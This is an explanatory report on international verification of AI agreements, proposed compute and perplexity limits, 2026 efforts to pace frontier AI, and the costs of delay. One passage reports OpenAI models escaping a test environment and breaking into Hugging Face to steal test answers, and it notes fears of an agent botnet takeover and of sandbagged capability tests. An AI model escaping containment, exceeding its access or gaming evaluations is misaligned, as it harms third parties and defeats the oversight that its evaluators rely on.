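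*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips rather than relying on searches for secret data centers, because many small sites can increasingly work together to train one model. Countries would register each chip's serial number and location, and inspectors would count the chips and install cameras to make sure none left. Inspectors could start immediately if governments let them in. Broken chips would stay on the register until someone witnessed their destruction, since an owner could otherwise report working chips as scrap.

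Existing chips are harder to count than new ones. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Sales records, informants and undercover operations could help find them, but a treaty limited to new chips would not cover them.

Chips could eventually report their own location. A chip would sign a reply to a nearby server with a secret key, and the server would time the reply. If it arrived within 10 milliseconds, the chip would have to be within 1,500 kilometers of the server, because no signal travels faster than light. But anyone who extracted the key could fake the reply from elsewhere, and current chips probably aren't secure enough to prevent a government from extracting the key.

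### Checking what the chips are doing

Inspectors also need to know whether a data center is running existing models, which a treaty might allow, or training a new one. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six largely independent layers of checks, so that a cheater would have to defeat all of them.

| Layer | How it works | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
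| Features built into chips | Chips keep a protected record of what they run | Basic versions exist, but not ones secure against governments |
| Network taps | Devices compare the traffic between chips with the declared work | Mostly designs |
| Power meters and other sensors | Inspectors check that the declared work explains all the activity | Meters exist; the analysis has unsolved problems |
| Whistleblower programs | Staff report violations confidentially | Ready to set up |
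| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and compare their answers | Ready to set up |
| National intelligence | Agencies use spies, intercepted messages and hacking | In use for other purposes |

The layers that rely on people could be used soonest, but nobody knows how well they would work. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one kind of tamper-resistant monitor in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Most of the technical methods they describe need years of research before they could be used.

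Companies and armies won't show a rival their models or data. One solution is a small data center that both sides have examined and trust. It would rerun a sample of the declared computing jobs, and inspectors would learn only whether the results matched. No such data center exists yet, and matching results is difficult because the same AI computation can give slightly different answers each time.

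Inspectors would then add up the declared jobs and check that too little computing time was left over for a forbidden training run. This is harder if the limit is low. At 10^15 operations a second per chip, 10,000 chips can do about 2.6 × 10^25 operations in a month. A run of 10^24 operations would use only 4 percent of that capacity, or 0.4 percent of the capacity of a data center ten times as large. Baker and colleagues designed their layers to oversee the use of thousands of chips for several months, so the layers suit a limit of around 10^26 operations much better than one of 10^24.

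Scher and Thiergart consider limits on the connections between chips especially promising. Inspectors could divide a data center into groups of 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and slow ones to the outside. The slow links could carry text to users but not the much larger updates that groups exchange when they train a model together. At 4 megabytes a second, a link could carry about a million tokens of text each second, but one round of updates for a model with 100 billion parameters, at two bytes each, would take about 14 hours. Training needs many thousands of rounds.

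Developers could weaken this check by compressing the updates or exchanging them less often. Reinforcement learning is also harder to detect, because much of its computation goes into generating attempts at tasks, which looks like ordinary use of a model.

### A draft treaty to halt AI

Under the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted, the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop AI from becoming more capable. The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer would have to submit its code and data for review and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would need no approval. People could keep using existing models, but could use no more than 10^23 operations to train them further.

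Owners would have to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s in a monitored facility. Together, 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. The table gives the draft's timetable and its estimates of how long different clusters would take to reach the 10^24 limit.

| H100s in the cluster | Time to reach 10^24 operations | Monitoring starts by |
|---|---|---|
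| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

Finding the largest clusters first makes sense because they are the most dangerous and the easiest to find. But the draft's deadlines for the smallest ones conflict. Its main text gives countries 120 days to move every covered cluster into a declared facility, while its timetable allows two years just to locate them all.

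The treaty would also restrict research on more efficient ways to train general-purpose AI, on training across scattered sites, and on better AI chips. Research on particular uses, such as drug discovery, would remain legal. Governments would interview researchers, keep track of where they worked and punish those who broke the rules. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. Tracking 5,000 people is feasible, but a small group with ordinary computers might still discover a better method, and inspectors would have little to look for.

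Scher and colleagues don't expect governments to accept all this at once. They sketch a path that starts with joint declarations and shared information about AI risks. Next, the two governments would set up secure communication channels and notify each other of large training runs. They would then test ways to verify chip use before adopting binding limits.

They also concede that a halt would have serious drawbacks. The world would give up useful new AI, perhaps for decades, and the United States would give up its lead. Inspections could leak secrets, industry and investors would lose money, and a government could abuse its new powers to monitor computers and researchers. They accept that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but think a halt is justified because they consider even a 10 percent risk of human extinction unacceptable. Someone who thinks the risk is much smaller, or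 that a shorter pause would remove most of it, could reasonably reject this trade-off.

### Penalties and the problem of a quick breakout

Under the draft, a country accused of cheating would have five days to explain itself. Its accuser could also request a surprise inspection, with access within 24 hours. But inspections need the consent of every member of an executive council whose first members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own sites. Each country would still use its own spies and satellites, and a refusal would arouse suspicion, but this evidence is less convincing than an inspection.

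Penalties would start with closer monitoring, confiscation of chips and economic sanctions. As a last resort, countries could sabotage or bomb a data center, and other countries would promise not to treat the attack as aggression. That promise is hard to believe if the data center belongs to a nuclear power, so the threat of attack would deter the United States or China mainly by making cheating more dangerous for everyone.

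Enforcement would also have to be fast, because the treaty leaves data centers in working order. At the speeds in the table, a country that seized 100,000 of its monitored chips could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about 12 days. Scher and colleagues think that destroying AI chips and chip factories might stretch this to a decade or more, but people would also lose the use of existing models. They mention other possible safeguards, such as switches that let each side permanently shut down the other's chips, or chips that stop working unless several countries renew their licenses. The switches would have to be extremely secure, since a hacker could use them too.

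A new US rule will test how well a government can control chips outside its borders. Chinese companies can avoid American export controls by renting Nvidia chips in other countries' data centers. Since November 19, 2026, the United States has required licenses for advanced AI chips used in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (2026).

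To enforce this rule, officials have to know who is using a chip as well as where it is. A customer could hide behind a shell company or spread its work over several suppliers. The rule is too new for anyone to know how often this will happen. According to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), the Chinese company Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access completely. If so, effective chip controls would slow a determined company considerably but not stop it. They would also give China another reason to make its own chips, which would make the supply chain harder to monitor.

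### Why a fixed compute limit leaks

Better methods steadily weaken a fixed compute limit. If the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling sixfold a year, a run that takes 10^26 operations today will take about 2.8 × 10^24 in two years and will fit under a limit of 10^24 after about two years and seven months. Scher and colleagues assume only a threefold fall each year, in which case the run would fit under the limit after about four years and two months.

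Hidden clusters would also become more dangerous. At the speeds in the table, 1,000 hidden chips would need more than three years for a run of 10^26 operations, giving inspectors plenty of time to find them. After two years of sixfold annual progress, the same chips could reach the same ability in about a month.

Regulators could lower the limit every year, but if methods improve sixfold a year, they would have to cut it from 10^24 to 2.8 × 10^22 within two years. Soon they would have to monitor university laboratories, and then home computers. This is why Scher and colleagues want to restrict research as well as compute. Even without a research ban, a halt would probably slow progress in methods, since developers would have fewer chances to test ideas on large models. But sudden advances would still be possible. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, alone cut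 the compute needed by a factor of about seven.

Developers have other ways around a limit on single training runs:

- **Copied weights.** At one byte each, a trillion parameters, also called weights, fit on a single hard drive. Nobody can recall the models that companies have already released for anyone to download, and thieves can copy the others.
- **Distillation.** A developer can train a small model on a stronger model's answers. For a model with 20 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of answers, this takes about 1.2 × 10^23 operations, well under the draft's limit. The count leaves out all the work that went into the stronger model.
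- **Further training.** A developer could improve an existing model through many small runs of reinforcement learning, so inspectors would have to add them up.

Existing models are a further problem because they can do AI research themselves. Scher and colleagues proposed controlling training because the models of August 2025 did not seem able to contribute much to that research. Anthropic estimates that a year later Claude was leading 26 percent of the company's AI research and development. A treaty signed now would therefore have to keep people from using existing models for forbidden research. Inspectors would have to look at what users were asking for, which is much more intrusive than counting chips.

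### Evaluators, whistleblowers and capability tests

People inside a company can notice things that chip records don't show, such as better methods. METR's assessment of Anthropic shows that outside evaluators can get useful access to a frontier company, but Anthropic could redact the most informative evidence. Evaluators enforcing a halt would need a legal right to see that evidence and report violations.

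Whistleblowers are most useful when a secret project needs many people. Suppose each person who knows about a forbidden project has a 0.5 percent chance of reporting it each year. The chance that at least one person reports it in a year is 92 percent if 500 people know and under 10 percent if only 20 do. The draft treaty would cancel confidentiality agreements that stop people from reporting violations and offer asylum to informants and their families. But a government can choose loyal staff and threaten them, which makes each person far less likely to speak up. The Soviet Union kept the full extent of its biological weapons program secret for well over a decade, even though the program had dozens of facilities.

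Governments or companies could also limit what models can do instead of how much compute developers use. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposed that a developer stop work on a model whenever it failed a test for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Other developers would stop work on similar models until they had adequate safeguards. This targets the danger directly and interferes less with harmless research than a compute limit would. But an agreement between competitors to stop work could break antitrust law, so governments might have to permit or require it.

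The tests are another weakness. A developer has to train a model before anyone can test it, and by then someone could steal it. The developer also has a reason to make the model look weaker than it is. Good tests are becoming harder to design, too. The title of METR's November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, describes AI's research abilities as "getting harder to measure".

### Pachocki's perplexity limit and Kaplan's reply

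In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a limit based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. For each token in a test text, a program records the probability p that the model gave to the correct token. The average of −ln p is the loss, and perplexity is e^loss. Models that predict text better have lower perplexity.

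OpenAI measures its models' loss on its own unpublished code. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and OpenAI's models began solving open mathematical problems once it reached about 0.76. This means the geometric mean of the probabilities the models gave to the correct tokens rose from 37 to 47 percent.

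Pachocki wants companies to promise not to pass a shared limit until they understand their models' behavior better and have better tools to monitor it. He doesn't say where the first limit should be or when it should start (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). A week later OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, also called for agreed limits, with safeguards in place before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

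A perplexity limit has fewer loopholes than a compute limit because it covers gains from better text-prediction methods as well as from extra chips. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, calls perplexity a good candidate for one of the measures the industry should track.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on December 4 with his own company's loss figures and three objections. Perplexity misses what models gain from reinforcement learning. Developers can shift the number by changing the training data or the format of the test. And a limit on it would push them toward more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives his figures for four OpenAI models, with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

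| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher, which is about a year's progress at the frontier's recent pace. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. These figures strongly support Kaplan's first objection. The third objection is a plausible prediction about how developers would respond, since reinforcement learning would be the obvious way to keep improving models.

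Companies also can't compare their models' losses directly, because each measures them on its own code. An outside evaluator could test every model on the same secret text, but The Rupture Brief says neither OpenAI essay includes outside checks. Kaplan suggests placing evaluators inside companies and combining several measures, including how well models can evade monitoring and how much they speed up AI research.

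Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates how much progress would continue under a perplexity limit. Among open-weight reasoning models, those built on base models of equal perplexity have improved about half as fast as the best such models (95 percent interval 35 to 75 percent). If the same held at the frontier, capability scores would rise by about 7 points a year instead of 14. Ivanov warns that the result may not carry over, especially if the limit led companies to put all their effort into later training. A perplexity limit could therefore help pace development, but a halt would need a separate limit on reinforcement learning.

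## Attempts to slow AI from 2023 to 2026

For three years, public calls to slow AI had almost no visible effect on the companies building it. That began to change in the summer of 2026, when the US government made Anthropic withdraw two models for several weeks, and OpenAI paused some of its training. Anthropic delayed a training run that autumn. The companies acted separately and have not agreed on a shared limit.

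### Early appeals

Tens of thousands of people signed the Future of Life Institute's March 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, but no laboratory paused (Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). Felstead thinks the letter failed because no company could be confident that the others would stop too. The institute's October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence had no more visible effect, and METR estimates that Anthropic's pace of progress has since roughly doubled.

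In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. According to Felstead, its conditions would require several well-funded companies in several countries to stop on the same terms, with each able to check the others. They would also have to agree in advance on what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides.

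### The June 2026 order to suspend two models

The same month, the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend its most capable models, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs. It used export controls, which restrict what foreigners may receive, but Anthropic could comply only by disabling the models for everyone. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the models were Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and that access returned after several weeks. Officials then decided that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had similar capabilities, and made OpenAI delay the model's full rollout and offer it in restricted tiers.

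The order is the clearest evidence that a government can stop a release, even by a leading company and without a new AI law, but it is much weaker evidence that a government can slow frontier AI development. Anthropic said that other companies' models already had the vulnerability that worried officials, and by November it had released two stronger versions of Fable.

President Trump signed a separate executive order on June 2 that set up a 30-day government review of powerful models before release. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, but Trump put off signing it after objections from industry figures, including his AI adviser, the investor David Sacks, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. Both June measures covered the release of models rather than their training.

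### The Hugging Face incident and the employees' letter

In July, many AI employees were reacting to a security breach at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems to steal the answers to the test they were taking. Hugging Face detected and contained the breach days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing.

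The employees' letter followed on July 28. It had 1,134 signatures on the first day (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and more than 1,200 a day later. The signers included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The letter asked the US government only to support work on the tools for a slowdown. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause".

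The incident had more direct consequences at OpenAI. The company has promised in its safety policy that if a model reaches a "critical" level of risk, it will pause development until it can build better controls. Several outside experts thought the incident might have reached that level, though OpenAI did not confirm it. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company paused frontier training efforts in August and moved resources to safety.

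OpenAI later disclosed that it had paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, which put it at a real competitive disadvantage. 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026) cites a TechCrunch report that the pause followed a series of security incidents, including unauthorized access to government websites. The pause shows that a frontier company will sometimes stop training without a treaty or a law, but OpenAI stopped only after its models had caused trouble, and it decided for itself when to resume.

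### Amodei's three steps

On September 12 Amodei published the first of his two essays on pacing. He gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was the Hugging Face incident, which had shown how a group of AI agents could behave. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a similar group could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

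He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

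Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, and the other two depend on rivals. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest American developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. It is much harder to agree on a specific number for that pace. Two months later, Leicht (2026) wrote in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knew what pacing would mean in practice, so its opponents were attacking things its supporters didn't want, and its supporters were promising benefits it might not bring.

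### Why rivals may not be allowed to agree

Nine days before Amodei's essay, five state legislators had proposed something similar to his second step. In *Lawmakers Behind Strictest US AI Laws Urge Tech Companies to Slow Down*, Gounardes, Bores and colleagues (2026), the lead lawmakers behind the three strongest state laws on frontier AI safety, in New York, California and Illinois, called on the companies to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately and to let third parties verify it. They also wanted laws, but thought AI was likely to move faster than governments.

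Sacks replied that the companies didn't need the government's permission to slow down, as Bolt (2026) reports in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*. A company acting alone doesn't need permission, as OpenAI had just shown, but an agreement between competitors to slow down may be illegal.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing their benefits against the harm to competition. But some agreements, including those to limit output, are illegal per se, meaning that they are illegal whatever their justification. Felstead argues that a coordinated pause could count as an agreement to limit output, since rivals would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

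Even under the rule of reason, safety might not be an adequate defense. An association of engineers once defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this as a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Judges might be more lenient about AI, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people outside any deal. But a company that lost could owe three times the damages, and state attorneys general could sue even if federal officials chose not to.

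The legal risk depends on how a pause works. If each company decides for itself under public pressure, there is no agreement to prosecute. Separate contracts between each company and the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses, are easier to defend than a direct agreement between companies. But the commitments, notifications, checks and penalties that make a pause credible are also what a prosecutor would use to prove that the companies had an agreement.

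Felstead suggests two remedies. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which are already reviewing their guidance on cooperation between competitors, could describe the kinds of safety pause they would judge under the rule of reason. This would reassure companies, but it would not stop private plaintiffs or states from suing. A better remedy would be a federal law requiring developers to stop when a model passes a capability threshold. Companies that stopped would then be obeying the law, so their pause could not be called a conspiracy.

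He doubted in June that Congress would pass such a law soon. Democrats have since won both houses and will take control in January 2027, and Senate Democrats are preparing a broad AI bill. But the bill would need President Trump's signature, as Parekh (2026) notes in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*.

### The White House accord

Trump chose a voluntary agreement instead. On September 29, he and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

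- internal controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave, during both training and use
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company fixes any problems

None of the layers limits how fast a company improves its models. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal requirements, so a company that ignored it would risk little more than embarrassment. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Amodei called the accord only "a start". The text leaves open the possibility of making these measures law. The outside auditors could also be useful later, because any agreement to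 slow down would need people inside the companies to check compliance.

### Talks between the United States and China

Amodei's third step has made the least progress. After a summit in September, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Trump and Xi met again in November, this time in Shenzhen. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks included this.

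These talks have been about accidents and weapons, and neither government has offered to slow AI training. Still, an incident channel is a sensible start. Scher and colleagues also include secure communication among the early steps toward a halt.

Amodei wants the United States to negotiate with China while keeping its controls on chip exports. The two policies partly conflict. The controls help preserve the American lead, which gives American companies more room to be careful, but they also give China a reason to suspect that a slowdown is another way to hold it back.

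### The five principles of November

On November 30 Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a possible law for frontier companies. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes much of it. The law would have five parts:

1. **Risk assessments.** Companies assess each new frontier model when they start training it or using it internally, and they publicly disclose serious incidents.
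2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or testers they license examine the models. The government can block a release, an internal use or a training run that poses an unacceptable risk.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company has to give outsiders the kind of access Anthropic has promised.
4. **A speed limit.** After training a much more capable model, a company waits before using it to improve future models. The wait is 60 to 90 days at first, and an agency can lengthen it substantially.
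5. **Pacing.** An agency blocks models that pass capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

The power to block training goes furthest. Parekh calls the combination of the second and fifth parts close to a license to train. In June the government could make Anthropic withdraw a finished model, while this law would let it prevent the company from building one.

For the fifth part, Amodei had also considered limiting the compute that companies use for capabilities research. He now prefers thresholds because they reward a company for making its models safer. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, prefers a limit on compute because officials can at least count chips. He accepts that the government should be able to block dangerous models, but expects constant disputes about which ones are too dangerous, because the science of risk assessment is so immature.

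### What Anthropic has done so far

Amodei's essay also lists steps that Anthropic has taken or is about to take. Outside evaluators have begun working inside the company. Anthropic has delayed pretraining (the text-prediction stage) of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. According to Amodei, no incident prompted the delay. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company is also moving more than 100 technical employees from frontier work to safety-related projects.

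Anthropic will also experiment with a short version of the waiting period. For the first 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it in research aimed at making future models more capable.

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. It is a substantial commercial sacrifice, since Anthropic would be giving up nearly half its lead if it were three months ahead. But the AI Futures Project's model predicts that the postponement will delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. Anthropic's researchers will keep finding better methods in the meantime, so the run that starts in January will probably produce a better model than one started in November would have.

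A 14-day wait also sets research back by less than 14 days, because the company can keep using its previous model. If the new model would make research twice as fast, the work done during the wait would have taken seven days with it, so the researchers lose seven days. In general, a wait of d days sets research back by d × (1 − 1/k) days, where k is how many times faster the new model makes research. If the new model makes research only 20 percent faster, the loss is a little over two days.

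These losses add up over successive models. Lifland's median estimate is that if Anthropic kept the 14-day rule throughout a period of rapid self-improvement, it would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. For the 60-to-90-day wait, the estimates are about two months and 3.5 to 5 months. These longer estimates rest on the generous assumption that the wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Lifland stresses that all the estimates are very uncertain.

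### OpenAI's proposal on the same day

Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. It proposes limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, with perplexity as a possible measure. The industry would raise the limits as companies proved their safeguards and confidence in safety grew.

Altman and Brockman argue that even a fully aligned AI could be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding. Better alignment would not remove that danger, so their reasoning supports a limit on how capable AI becomes, while Amodei's supports a limit on how fast it advances. They agree with him that common standards are needed so that careful companies don't fall behind. But according to Parekh, they name no government role or enforcer, so their proposal has the same weakness as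 any voluntary promise between rivals. It could also face the antitrust problem, which a legal mandate like Amodei's would avoid.

### Too much regulation or too little

Sacks called Amodei's November plan regulatory capture, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). Regulatory capture means that regulated companies shape the rules for their own benefit. The suspicion is reasonable, since Anthropic is a market leader and had sold shares to the public less than two weeks earlier. Anthropic could also pay for assessments, audits and resident evaluators more easily than a new company trying to reach the frontier.

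Several details of the plan count against the charge, though. A company looking for protection would normally want a federal law that overrode stricter state laws and shielded it from lawsuits. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) shows that Amodei opposes both. He wants states to be able to pass stricter laws in most areas, and says that complying with the law should not protect a company from liability. The waiting period would also most hurt whichever company had the best new model, which at present would often be Anthropic.

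The political scientist Dave Karpf shares Sacks's distrust of the companies but reaches a different conclusion. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry police itself, especially if the company that is winning leads the effort. The White House accord largely lets the industry police itself.

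Advocates of a pause think the plan is far too weak. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI developers to someone driving at 90 kilometers an hour through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. He thinks the driver needs to stop. He had described Amodei's September proposal as slowing to 50, but changed the figure to 85 after reading about the 14-day wait. He assumes that six more generations of Claude separate self-improvement from the critical level of capability, so the 14-day waits would add up to at most 12 weeks.

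Lifland supports the first three of Amodei's principles and likes the idea of a waiting period, but thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The United States leads China by much less than that, so American companies can't gain that much time without an international agreement. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to convince China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would resume development, but only as fast as the United States needed to avoid losing.

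The main risk in that plan is that American companies would give up part of their lead before knowing whether China would respond. Leicht, who finds pacing more promising, calls it a blunder to halt progress and then resume from a worse position. Whether the risk is worth taking depends mostly on how long it takes to make advanced AI safe. If that takes one or two extra years, the companies' existing lead might cover much of the time, but ten years would require an agreement that includes China.

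### Amodei on a temporary halt

In the November essay, Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build it first, its benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

Amodei's most recent statement is less absolute. He said a temporary halt could be worth considering if other major countries joined, according to EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers*. He doubted such an agreement would last, and preferred to slow AI worldwide through national regulation, chip export controls, limits on distillation and faster adoption of safeguards. He thought these measures could, in an optimistic scenario, provide one or two extra years for safety work.

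The two statements are compatible if the essay was about a pause that some major powers would not join. A halt that included China would remove the first of his three reasons, and a short one would only delay the benefits of AI. That leaves feasibility as his main objection, so the talks with China and the work on verification matter more to his position than they did when he thought a pause would be a mistake even if everyone agreed to it.

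## What delay would cost and what it would buy

Even if every major power were willing to stop AI development, they would have to decide whether stopping was worth it. A delay gives researchers more time to make AI safe, but it also postpones the wealth and medicine AI might bring, and some people who would have benefited die in the meantime. The answer depends mostly on how much danger the extra time removes, which nobody can yet measure.

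### Lost growth

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a study for the research organization RAND, simulates an advanced economy from 2025 to 2045. It compares AI tools, which only make workers and researchers more productive, with AI agents, which can replace people and multiply as computing gets cheaper. Over 1,000 runs with randomly drawn inputs, growth averages 2.0 percent a year with tools and 5.8 percent with agents.

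Sytsma describes the agent economy as nearly four times as large by 2045, and the table of results gives 3.55 times. A gap of 3.8 percentage points in annual growth, however, compounds to about 2.1 times in 20 years. The size and growth figures are both correct, because a few runs with explosive growth raise the average size far more than they raise the average growth rate. If agents add nothing to annual growth in one run and 7.6 points in another, the average gain is 3.8 points. But the agent economy ends up the same size as the economy without agents in the first run and 4.2 times as large in the second, an average of 2.6 times.

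Median growth with agents is 4.6 percent a year, which makes the economy about 1.65 times larger after 20 years than it would be without them. That is a better guide to the typical cost of banning agents, but it is probably still too high, because the model assumes that agents are safe, can fully replace people and always have enough electricity.

A delay costs much less than a ban. Sytsma estimates that reaching the date when agents can multiply one year sooner is worth about 60 percent of a year's GDP in the median run, or roughly $18 trillion for the United States. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) uses a value of about $10 million for an American life, which comes to $3,400 trillion for the whole population. On those figures, a one-year delay is worth its economic cost if it cuts the chance of human extinction by about half a percentage point. In Sytsma's most explosive runs, the delay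 would have to cut that chance by more than 3 points.

### Deaths during a delay

Lost growth is easier to accept than lost lives. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) points out in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that about 170,000 people die every day. That is 62 million a year, or about 0.75 percent of everyone alive.

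About 0.75 percent of the world's population dies each year. If AI would have prevented all of these deaths, a two-year delay would let 1.5 percent of the population die. Extinction would kill everyone, so the delay would save more of the people now alive than it would let die if it cut the chance of extinction by more than about 1.5 percentage points. In general, the break-even cut in percentage points is the length of the delay in years × 0.75 × the share of deaths that AI would have prevented.

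| Assumption | Break-even cut, two-year delay | Break-even cut, ten-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| AI would have saved everyone who dies | 1.5 points | 7.5 points |
| AI would have saved half | 0.75 points | 3.75 points |
| AI would have saved one in ten | 0.15 points | 0.75 points |
| AI would have saved everyone, but future generations count too | 0.09 points | 0.45 points |

The last row assumes that 130 million people are born each year, about the current rate, for the next 1,000 years. Extinction would prevent all those births, while a delay would prevent almost none.

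The first row greatly overstates the harm of a short delay. New treatments need trials, factories and doctors, so even a superintelligent AI would not save everyone in its first two years. Scientists could also keep using existing models for medical research during a pause in training.

Counting years of life instead of deaths can lower the threshold further. If AI would have given each person who died during the delay ten more years, while the average person would lose 40 years in an extinction, a two-year delay would break even by cutting extinction risk by about 0.4 percentage points instead of 1.5. But if AI ended aging, a person who died during the delay would lose about as many years as a person killed in an extinction, and the threshold would return to 1.5 points.

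A delay can also increase the risk. Suppose a careful developer's AI has a 10 percent chance of causing extinction and a careless one's has a 20 percent chance. If a pause that binds only the careful developer raises the careless one's chance of finishing first from 30 to 50 percent, the overall risk rises by 2 percentage points, from 13 to 15 percent. Safety work would have to remove more than those 2 points to justify the delay.

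Delay is risky even for someone who cares only about humanity's long-term survival, because a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could happen first. If such dangers carry a 0.1 percent chance of extinction each year, waiting another year makes sense only if it reduces the risk from AI by more than about 0.1 percentage points. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the risk from AI against these dangers and finds that accepting an AI risk of a few percent could easily be rational for humanity.

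### Jones on growth and extinction

Jones asks how much extinction risk people should accept for faster growth. In his first model, AI raises consumption by 10 percent for each year it runs but carries a constant yearly risk of killing everyone. People should keep running it as long as:

yearly extinction risk × value of a year of life < yearly growth

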